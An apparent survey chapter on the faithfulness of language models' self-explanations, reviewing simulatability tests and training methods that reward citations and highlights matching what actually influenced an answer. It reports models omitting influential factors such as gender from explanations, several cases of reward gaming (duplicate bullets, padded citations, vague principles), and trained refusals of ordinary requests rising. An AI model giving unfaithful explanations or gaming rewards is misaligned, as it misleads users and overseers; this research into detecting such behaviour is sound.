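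No explanation could have brought NSG to 100%, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach 77.8%. The model scored 35.6%, a little under half of that.

NSG also varied widely between tasks. It averaged 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where several small and medium-sized models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so a predictor would have done better to ignore that model's explanations.

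### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong when given it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers of deaths, it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its explanation had not mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

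In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left race and marital status out of its explanation of an income prediction, then changed the prediction when those features changed. Such omissions were not typical of misleading explanations. On the income task, explanations misled every predictor more often when a person's education or occupation changed, but no more often than usual when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly struggle to describe complicated judgements, rather than hiding social bias. That may be right on average, but a model could still react to a particular applicant's name and leave that out of its explanation.

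The 5% to 15% figure probably overestimates how often explanations do harm. It includes every case in which all five predictors were wrong with the explanation, even if they would all have been wrong without it. Some of the other errors will have come from the models' own inconsistency. A fairer count would include only cases in which the explanation turned correct predictions into wrong ones.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

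Some of the gain may have little to do with the model's reasons. Without explanations, the predictors expected too many changes. When the model gave the same answer to both profiles, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. Explanations lowered this to 12% to 20%. Almost any text that argued for the original answer might have made the predictors more likely to predict it again.

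Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family, and left out predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation:

| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
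| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and none of the five differences is likely to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. A model's self-knowledge advantage is how much better it explains its own behaviour than another model can.

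The advantage is small. The substitute explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, although the models that wrote them had only a matching answer in common with the original model. Most of what made the explanations useful was therefore available to a model that knew only the question and the answer. The predictors were wrong about 28% of the time without explanations, so an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points means roughly 5 to 12 more correct predictions in every 1,000.

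One case from the employee data shows what the remainder can consist of. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that the employee had joined recently, while Sonnet stressed low pay, a junior post, age and education. In the second profile, the employee had more education and had been there longer, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

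GPT-5.2 could have written the better explanation without inspecting its own computation. The training that makes it give weight to an employee having joined recently may also make it mention this when asked why employees leave. In a summary of their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that models may simply have learned facts about themselves in training. One test would be to give GPT-5.2 the profile and the answer in a new chat, tell it that another model had answered, and ask for an explanation. If that explanation worked equally well, the advantage would come from the model's general habits.

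The comparison may also make the models' explanations look better than they are. Each substitute explanation came from another model, which was explaining only its own answer. An outsider who had studied hundreds of GPT-5.2's earlier answers might explain its answers as well as GPT-5.2 does, or better.

The advantage cannot come entirely from hidden reasoning, which some models write out before they answer and could draw on in their explanations. The Gemma 3 models do no such reasoning and still had a small advantage. When Mayne and colleagues switched reasoning off in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and swapped their explanations, the advantages were 8.9 and 3.4 points.

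### Training a model to predict the effect of a deletion

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked a question much closer to highlighting, which was whether an answer would change if part of the input disappeared. They added a hint to multiple-choice exam questions, such as "Hint: The answer is B", with the letter chosen at random. The procedure has three steps:

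1. The target model, whose behaviour needs explaining, answers each question with the hint and without it.
2. A second model, the explainer, reads the question with the hint. It predicts whether the target's answer would change if the hint were removed, and what the answer would then be.
3. Training on about 12,600 such examples adjusts the explainer towards the correct predictions. The target stays as it was.

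The explainer can start as a copy of the target (self-trained) or as a different model (cross-trained). The researchers ran the experiment in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested on about 1,400 new questions:

| Target | Explainer | Whole prediction correct | Whether the answer changes (F1) | Answer without the hint correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 | 35.3% |
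| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B, cross-trained | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, self-trained | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 8.1% | 33.4 | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B, cross-trained | 56.7% | 71.3 | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, self-trained | 63.8% | 74.2 | 75.3% |

Without training, both models were very poor at predicting whether removing the hint would change their answers. Removing it changed about two thirds of Qwen's answers in the test set, but untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. This agrees with the earlier finding that models cannot reliably predict which edits would change their own answers.

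Self-training beat cross-training by 25 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama on the strictest measure. Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, so the result cannot mean only that one of them is a better explainer in general. This is much stronger evidence of a self-knowledge advantage than the swap test provides, although it comes from two small models and a narrow task.

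However, a self-trained explainer can easily make the right prediction by answering the exam question without the hint and comparing that answer with the one it would give with the hint. This works because the explainer began as a copy of the target and usually has the same knowledge and gaps. Llama did not begin as a copy of Qwen, so it can't rely on this method to predict Qwen's answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the task resembles earlier tests of whether models can predict their own outputs. An explainer that succeeds this way is rerunning the decision and has not necessarily detected how the hint affected it. The correct prediction is still just as useful to a reader who wants to know whether the hint mattered.

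Li and colleagues also trained explainers on questions about a model's internals, where rerunning the question is not enough. In one task, the explainer had to describe which kinds of text activate a given pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain itself, scored 76.2 out of 100, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 and the far larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 74.1 at best. But Llama 3 8B, a separate model whose internal activity is very similar, scored 77.0. Similar internals seem to help, even when the explainer is a different model.

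### Do explanations help people as well?

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a yes-or-no follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. When they later saw GPT-4's explanation as well, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

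Hong and Roth count this as evidence that explanations help people. The gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which chance could easily produce. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, which is worrying because they had so little reason for it. One of them read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a persuasive detail led someone to change a right prediction to a wrong one.

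Language models seemed to gain far more than the volunteers did from the same kind of explanation. On average, accuracy rose by about 15 points when GPT-4.1 made the predictions and by about 30 when the weaker GPT-3.5 did. But only the models could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth scored every refusal as an error. In one typical set of questions, explanations raised the share that GPT-4.1 guessed on from 76.8% to 91.9%, but its accuracy on those guesses rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. About 13 of the 15 points gained in that set came from guessing more often.

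A model's predictions are also a doubtful substitute for a person's. On the questions that both answered, the model made the same prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing between yes and no. This is compatible with the earlier result from Hase and colleagues, since two observers can rank explanations similarly while disagreeing about many individual questions. But it means a good NSG doesn't guarantee that a tenant or recruiter would benefit from the explanation.

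The predictor may not need the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that a small classifier gave to texts such as film reviews and biographies. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet predictors given only the task and the label names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding important words, written reasons or descriptions of the classifier's internal concepts changed few predictions. The gains were small for three of the four predictors, and Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse pattern.

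Replacing the label names with "Class_1" and "Class_2" stops a predictor from solving the task directly, but it creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only revealed which real label each number stood for, and it beat every method based on internal concepts.

Mayne and colleagues' test is less exposed to these problems. It uses ordinary names for its labels, and its questions have no answer that a capable model can be expected to know. On the six tasks with a correct answer, the Qwen 3 models' average accuracy was between 49% and 62%. Still, the two strongest predictors in the test gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. A stronger predictor can work out more without an explanation, so the measured value of the same explanation will probably shrink as predictors improve.

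### How far this reaches highlights

Most of this evidence concerns free-text explanations, which can convey more information than a highlight. From the explanation "I predicted heart disease because the patient is over 60", a predictor can infer what to expect for a younger patient. A highlight on the patient's age does not show whether being older made the diagnosis more or less likely. The profiles are also only a few sentences long, and every feature in them is relevant to the question, whereas most of a forty-page lease has nothing to do with repairs. Mayne and colleagues tried only one set of ordinary text questions, about social stereotypes, and NSG on it was only 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

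The closest test of highlights comes from Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. It always had the whole passage. In some conditions it also received a sentence or word that a deletion method called MExGen had identified as the most influential, introduced by a fixed phrase. The table shows the change in the percentage of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly:

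| Added explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Model's explanation, written after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

A highlighted sentence helped the predictor more than the explanation the model gave after answering, and a single highlighted word did not help. This is encouraging for highlights of whole sentences. However, showing the predictor a highlighted word along with the sentence lowered the gain in all three models, even though it added information. The score must therefore depend partly on how the predictor reacts to the way the information is presented.

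It is also unclear which answer the explanations were for. Hong and Roth describe them as explanations of the first answer, but in both examples they print, the step-by-step reasoning is about the second question. In one, the second question asks about the founding of an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the reasoning states that the passage does not mention that office. This practically tells the predictor that the model will decline to answer. If the highlighted sentences were chosen in the same way, they would point to the passage that contains the second answer, and the gain would be weak evidence of how well a highlight reveals a model's general behaviour.

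Much of the gain also carried over between models. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. As in the swap test, most of the improvement came from information about the task.

MExGen chose these highlights from outside the model, so they do not show whether a model can highlight its own sources. None of these studies gave a predictor a highlight that the model itself had written, but Li and colleagues' method could produce one. A trained explainer would predict, for each sentence of the lease, whether removing it would change the answer, and highlight the sentences for which it predicted a change. Like other methods based on single deletions, this one would miss sentences that repeat each other. The training used only hints of one form, placed at the end of a question, so the method would need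 testing on ordinary documents first.

A researcher could easily measure NSG for highlights by showing a predictor the lease, the answer "24 hours" and the model's highlight, then asking what the model would answer if sentence three said 48 hours. But most highlights are unsurprising. A predictor without the highlight would already expect the answer to follow sentence three, so highlighting that sentence would add almost nothing, even if the highlight was perfectly faithful. If the model was answering from memory, the predictor would be wrong with or without the highlight, and NSG would again be zero. The test would distinguish good highlights from bad ones mainly when the model behaves unexpectedly, such as when it takes the notice period from the 60 days in sentence five.

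## Training models to point to the text they used

Li and colleagues were able to train explainers to predict the effect of deleting a hint because they could measure that effect. A model that highlights text needs a similar training signal, but nobody has a record of what caused each answer, so developers have to reward something else that they can measure.

Many recent systems reward models for citing text that supports a statement. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents that write research reports, and bases 60% of its citation reward on how well the cited text supports the statements and 40% on format. A model could earn this reward with citations that had no influence on what it wrote. *ATTRICITE* (2026) shows Qwen3-4B a passage from a published paper, which the model did not write, and rewards it for finding the source that the author cited there. Rewarding only correct answers did not help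 in the planting tests of *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*.

A few research groups instead base the training signal on the model's own behaviour. They delete text, insert text or calculate which words most influenced the answer, and then reward explanations that match the result.

### A reward for citing text the answer needs

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, built a reward from the two erasure measures. They take one statement from the model's response and compute its probability with different parts of the document present:

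drop = log p(statement | C) − log p(statement | C without E)

hold = log p(statement | E) − log p(statement | C)

Here C is the whole document and E is the cited text. The first line is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale, and the second is sufficiency with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. When the two are added, log p(statement | C) cancels out:

reward = log p(statement | E) − log p(statement | C without E)

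A citation therefore earns a high reward if the model would make the statement from the cited text alone and would not make it from everything else. If the lease says 31 hours, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.98 with only sentence three and 0.001 without it, the reward is −0.02 + 6.91, or 6.89. The table compares this citation with two others, using invented probabilities:

| Lease | Text cited | Probability with only that text | Probability without it | Reward |
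|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 hours | Sentence three | 0.98 | 0.001 | 6.89 |
| 31 hours | Ban on pets | 0.001 | 0.99 | −6.90 |
| 31 hours | Whole lease | 0.99 | 0.001 | 6.90 |
| 24 hours | Sentence three | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 24 hours | Ban on pets | 0.80 | 0.99 | −0.21 |
| 24 hours | Whole lease | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

Sentence three scores higher than the ban on pets in both leases, but the gap shrinks from 13.8 to 0.4 when the model can guess the answer. If the model were certain of the answer without the lease, every citation would score about zero and the model could learn nothing from training. Trinh and colleagues found such a decline in practice after a model had learned the documents in training. Scores based on the probability of its response fell, while scores from a method that uses its internal representations hardly changed.

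The reward also handles repeated facts differently from a test that deletes a single sentence. If sentences three and seven both give the 31-hour rule, citing only one earns nothing, because the model can still get the same answer from the other, while citing both earns about 7. A model trained this way should learn to cite every passage that repeats the fact, which helps readers who want to see all the evidence.

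Like the erasure tests, the reward favours longer citations. Citing the whole lease scores slightly higher than citing only the right sentence, so Chuang and colleagues had to add limits.

### Choosing citations and learning to write them

Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to cite numbered sentences. In best-of-N selection, the model writes a statement and then up to ten alternative citations for it, and a program keeps the citation with the highest reward. The program rejects citations longer than 384 tokens unless they cover a single sentence. The model often repeats a citation, so on average only 4.8 of the candidates were different.

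In one example, the model summarised a government report on privacy law, and one statement drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model's first citation left out 302 and wrongly included 305, and its reward was 0.547. The best candidate cited the right three sentences and scored 0.578. The program replaces only the citation, so the statement stayed the same.

Generating and scoring candidates for every statement takes time, so the researchers also used preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the better one in each pair more likely relative to the other. For 2,000 documents and questions, they paired the original response with a copy that had the best-of-N citations. After this training, the model writes better citations on its first attempt.

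The winning citations tended to be slightly longer, so a model could learn simply to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the losing citations until both had the same number of sentences. On the HotpotQA questions, citation F1 rose from 64.1 to 71.5 with this length balancing. Without it, F1 fell to 60.5 and the average citation grew from 84 tokens to 153. Even with balancing, when the model was trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195 tokens and F1 dropped back to 64.4.

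Across five datasets, F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with best-of-N selection, to 77.9 with preference training and to 79.1 with both. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement, so these scores measure support, although the reward measures influence. The rise suggests that the text a statement depends on usually supports it too, but it doesn't show how much more faithful the citations became.

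ContextCite, which estimates influence directly, scored only 68.9 even with 256 deletions, while LongCite-8B had scored 73.8 before it received any reward for influence. Chuang and colleagues explain that ContextCite has to estimate the importance of every sentence from scratch, while their program only chooses among sensible candidates. That may be right, but a method that found the true causes perfectly could still lose points whenever the model had relied on text that did not support its statement. Deleting the cited sentences from new documents, before and after training, would test influence more directly.

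### Training on the most influential word

For each training text, Doi and colleagues defined the correct highlight as the word whose redaction most lowered the probability of the model's own answer. For "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". They trained two models based on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 of these examples, mixed with 10,000 of the models' original training examples to prevent forgetting.

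To test the trained models, the researchers redacted the word each model named and checked whether its answer changed:

| Task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of social media posts | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Topic of a news item | 24.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% | 28.1% |

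The 30% score on sentiment is close to the maximum of about 34% that the 7B model could reach by highlighting one word. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead left the score at 12.6%, so practice at classifying sentiment does not explain the gain. The method failed on news topics, where the word the 7B model named mattered less often after training than before.

Some of the improvement carried over to the other two tasks. After the 13B model was trained on sentiment, the words it named changed its answer more often, by 7.2 points on inference and 4.4 on news. On sentiment, it also got better at redacting the important word itself and at editing the text to change the answer, two kinds of explanation it had not practised. These outputs look very different from a single word, so the model had learned more than how to format its answer.

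Doi and colleagues also looked at which words the 13B model chose. For posts, it often chose negations and emotional words such as "hate", and for news, it chose "Iraq" and "Google". They take this as a sign that the model had not learned a fixed trick. But a person who had never used the model would probably have chosen the same words. The model may have learned to find the most telling word in any text, and that word would usually be the influential one too. Training the model on words that had influenced a different model, and comparing the results, would show whether it had learned anything about itself.

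### Mentioning a factor only when it changed the answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the insertion test into a reward. They inserted either a random word or an opinion favouring a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and compared the model's answers with and without the insertion. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. This reward is a version of Phi-CCT for single examples.

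The researchers first tried supervised training, teaching the model to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the insertion had changed its answer. On new examples, the correlation between Qwen3-8B's predictions and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B are less reliable because the paper's text and tables disagree. Even after this training, when the researchers asked the models to explain their answers, the models did not mention the insertion's influence and often wrote that the word had not affected their decision.

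Reinforcement learning on the explanations themselves worked better. The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The table shows Phi-CCT on new examples from the training datasets and on two datasets that the models had not trained on:

| Model and insertion | Same datasets, before | Same datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
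|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The best score on the familiar datasets was 0.664. Performance transferred consistently to new datasets only for opinions, although Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer as consistent. For random words, both models stayed below 0.1 on the new datasets. An opinion comes in one of a few set phrases at the end of the question, so a model can learn to recognise it in any dataset, while a random word could be almost anything.

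Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. The largest effect was in Llama, where training on opinions raised the score on random words from 0.05 to 0.18. The paper's text reverses the direction, describing the result as transfer from random words to opinions, and cites it as a hint that Llama had learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. But the paper's table shows a score of only 0.06 in that direction, which removes most of the support for this argument.

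A model can also earn the reward by mentioning the text without disclosing that it influenced the answer. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to judge whether a cyclist riding down the road was fixing his bike. It changed its answer to C, "maybe", after reading that a colleague had chosen that option. Before training, its explanation did not mention the colleague. After training, it added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This earned full marks, although a reader would conclude that the model had only agreed with the colleague. Highlights are less open to this problem, because marking the colleague's remark as the basis of the answer explicitly presents it as an influence.

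### Comparing the words behind the answer and the explanation

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the model's answer and to its explanation of that answer, instead of looking at what the explanation mentioned. They called the explanation self-consistent if the same words drove both.

They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

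ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. A score of 1 means identical rankings and a score near 0 means unrelated ones. Suppose only four words of the lease count:

| Word | Rank for the answer | Rank for explanation A | Rank for explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| repairs | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| landlord | 3 | 2 | 1 |
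| pets | 4 | 4 | 2 |

For explanation A, the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For explanation B, they add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/60 = −0.6. A would therefore be the better explanation in a training pair.

Admoni and colleagues built the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank in this way. It covers more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The answers come from four sets of multiple-choice questions. In one example, the 3B model chose "windy" in a question about sails. Its best explanation, that wind fills the sails, scored 0.25, and its worst, about calm seas, scored 0.08. Correct answers did not consistently score higher than wrong ones, so a high score does not indicate that the answer is right.

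The researchers then trained each model to prefer the best of its five explanations over the worst. With LIME as the importance measure, the 8B model's average score on the common-sense questions of ECQA rose from 0.182 to 0.206. Training it only to copy the best explanations lowered the score to 0.107, so the model apparently needed the contrast with bad ones. The gain from preference training was small. Before training, the best of five explanations already averaged 0.313, so by this measure a user would do much better to generate five explanations and keep the best. When the researchers repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, scores barely changed, with the worst explanations going from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

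The gains also depended on the method used to measure importance. Models trained with LIME did not improve when the researchers measured importance with gradients, and vice versa. The two methods picked the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random orderings of five explanations would give the same figures on average, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. The choice of method therefore almost entirely determined which explanation counted as the best for training.

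A high score would not necessarily help the tenant either. The model might explain its answer by writing "Landlords usually have to give a day's warning". The number in sentence three might strongly influence that wording, but the explanation would not point to the sentence. A better way to train highlights would be to compare the highlighted words directly with the words that influenced the answer.

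### Earning the reward without explaining better

A model games a reward when it raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. The longer citations in *SelfCite* are one example, and repetition is another. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) trains a model to reason about patients' health records and list its evidence in bullet points. In an early run, every supported bullet earned credit, even if it repeated an earlier one. Responses with ten or more duplicate bullets earned an average reward of 0.63, versus 0.15 for those with fewer than three.

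If two of four bullets have support, the average is 50%. If the model repeats one of the supported bullets eight more times, ten of twelve have support and the average rises to 83%, but the doctor learns nothing new. In the final run, after a change to the reward, responses shrank from 10.1 bullets to 7.8 while the number of distinct supported findings rose.

This work also comes closer than most recent citation training to rewarding influence. Its training includes a term for whether the evidence is sufficient, and the researchers monitor how probable the answer is when the model sees only its bullets. But sufficiency is weak evidence of influence, as the 24-hour lease showed.

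Cheah and colleagues looked for several kinds of gaming. Half of their training examples had an insertion that changed the answer and half did not, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would earn only 0.5 on average. They also checked whether the models copied large parts of the prompt to make sure they included the right word. The share of copied words did not rise significantly in explanations that correctly mentioned an influential insertion.

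The explanations did become shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. Cheah and colleagues call this a risk-averse strategy, since a model that writes less is less likely to mention a harmless word by accident. They acknowledge that shorter explanations may also leave out context that a human reviewer needs. In a highlighting tool, the same tendency could lead the model to highlight nothing whenever it was uncertain.

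Vague explanations, such as a highlight that covers a whole page, are harder to catch. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe which requests it would refuse, and rewarded descriptions that fitted its behaviour. In early attempts, the model often reported following the principle "be safe" in every situation. That principle fits almost any behaviour, so it doesn't help predict which requests the model will refuse. The researchers then asked for specific conditions, and had several judges with conflicting ethical outlooks score each description. Such judges tend to split over a vague rule but should agree on a precise one.

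### Whether the answers change as well

Rewarding a model when its answer and explanation agree can change either one. Pres and colleagues separated the two effects. When they updated mainly the explanations, a second model became much better at predicting refusals (Normalized Simulatability Gain rose from −9% to 81%). When they updated the behaviour to fit the stated rules, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%, but Normalized Simulatability Gain was −29%. The model also refused about 10% of ordinary requests, up from 1%.

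Changing a model's behaviour to match its stated rule may be welcome when the rule is better than what the model does, but it is a bad idea for highlights. A model that had to make its answers fit its highlights might learn to highlight the 60 days in sentence five and then answer "60 days", which would be wrong even though the highlight was faithful.

Unplanned changes in the model's behaviour also make some of the results hard to interpret. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the answer before training started and kept using those labels, though some may have become false as the model changed. They acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from answers drifting towards the old labels. They did not measure this drift or any change in accuracy.

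Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but their table shows large ones. After the 7B model was trained to name influential words, its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 53.2% on news topics and from 76.0% to 68.5% on inference. On sentiment it rose from 73.7% to 80.4%. The drop on inference casts doubt on the large gain on that task, a rise from 19.9% to 45.7% in how often redacting the named words changed the answer. A model whose answers have become less stable will change them more often after any deletion, whichever words it names. Redacting random words before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from this instability.

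Training can also change what drives a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. Admoni and colleagues had the original model answer and the trained model explain. For Llama 3.1 8B on ECQA, this kept most of the gain, scoring 0.202 compared with 0.206 when the trained model did both. For Llama 3.2 3B, the score rose from 0.225 to only 0.227 with the original model's answers, but to 0.247 with the trained model's. Nearly all of the smaller model's improvement therefore depended on the trained model also giving the answers, although its accuracy had changed by only one point.

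Best-of-N selection doesn't affect answer correctness, because it changes only the citations. The preference training in *SelfCite* barely changed correctness, which was 69.6 before and 69.8 after. But when Chuang and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to cite by training it on citations from ContextCite, its correctness fell from 71.7 to 64.6, probably because they had not mixed in general instructions.

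Developers can also protect the quality of the answers by rewarding it directly. In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025), rewarding only citations raised citation F1 by 56% on familiar legal questions, but made the answers less complete and less consistent than before training. Developers can instead include the model's original answers in the training data, as *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) does with answers to altered questions, so that training on the explanations does not change the answers.

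### Learning about causes or learning one test

If a model has learned to report causes, it should do well on kinds of influence that were absent from its training. Hints and inserted words are a narrow sample of what can influence an answer, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in thousands of realistic conversations and tested its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

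Each experiment gives a claim known to be true or false, such as "renaming the inputs would change this description". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to judge claims about their own behaviour. Both improved substantially on new conversations, on conversations from a different source, and on hint tests not used in their training. The training transferred much more broadly than Cheah and colleagues found.

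However, the models may have learned about model behaviour in general rather than their own. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and the claim, did about as well as the trained models on the new conversations. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for models predicting their own behaviour, although Li and colleagues had found one in experiments with hints. The results may differ because a model can easily redo an exam question without its hint, but working out how an edit would change a long reply is much harder.

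Someone who only wants to know what influenced an answer need not care whether the prediction comes from self-knowledge. The weaker results from training on open-ended explanations matter more. The larger model improved from 59% to 68% at attributing its answers to a hint, and the smaller one did not improve. On the new conversations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

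Karvonen and colleagues also warn that success with hints can be misleading. They report that the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on more general questions. The scores above 0.6 for planted opinions therefore don't reliably predict how well the same training would work on an ordinary lease.

There is better evidence that a model can learn to report a tendency nobody has described to it. Pres and colleagues trained a model to produce flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with its own hidden bias, but told it the bias of only 50. They then rewarded the model for stating biases that matched its own flips of 40 others. On the last 10 coins, which were not used in this second stage, the match between the stated bias and the model's flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A model trained directly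 on the true biases of the other 90 coins reached about the same score, 0.62. This is progress in self-description, but the model was reporting a stable tendency, and a highlight has to identify what affected one particular answer.

To find out whether training had improved highlights in that sense, a researcher could train a model with the deletion reward, then test it by changing the notice period and by planting words in the ban on pets. The researcher would also need to train a second model on the first one's deletion results, to see whether it could place the highlights equally well. Finally, the researcher would need to check that the first model still gave the same answers as before training.

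## Making the model answer from the highlighted text alone

Training can only make a highlight more likely to match what influenced the answer. Another approach limits what can influence the answer. In the first step, a model selects passages from the document, and in the second, a model writes the answer from those passages alone.

With the tenant's lease, a program first gives a model the question and all six sentences and asks it to copy the ones that matter. The model copies sentence three. The program then opens a new session that contains only the question and sentence three, and the model answers "24 hours". If x is the document, q the question, h the highlight and y the answer:

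h = select(x, q)

y = answer(h, q)

The document does not appear in the second line, so two leases that produce the same highlight must produce the same answer, apart from random variation, however much the rest of their text differs. This is not guaranteed when the model writes the highlight after the answer.

But the model can still answer from memory in the second step. Suppose the first step wrongly selects the ban on pets. A model that would guess "24 hours" eight times in ten will usually give that answer anyway, and the program will present the ban on pets as its source. Letting the model decline when the passage does not contain the answer helps, and this worked well with the simple prompt in Deswal's test.

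Deleting the passage is a poor way to find out whether an answer came from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) scored methods for identifying where a claim came from on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and removing the whole context scored 0.62 to 0.75. According to the paper, this is because deletion never forces the model to choose between conflicting values. With two separate steps, the tenant can force that choice by changing "24" to "48" in the highlight and running only the second step again. If the answer is still "24 hours", it came from memory.

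### From beer reviews to FRESH

An early system of this kind came from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. One network selected words from a beer review, and another predicted the reviewer's rating from those words alone. The researchers trained the two together to minimise a cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

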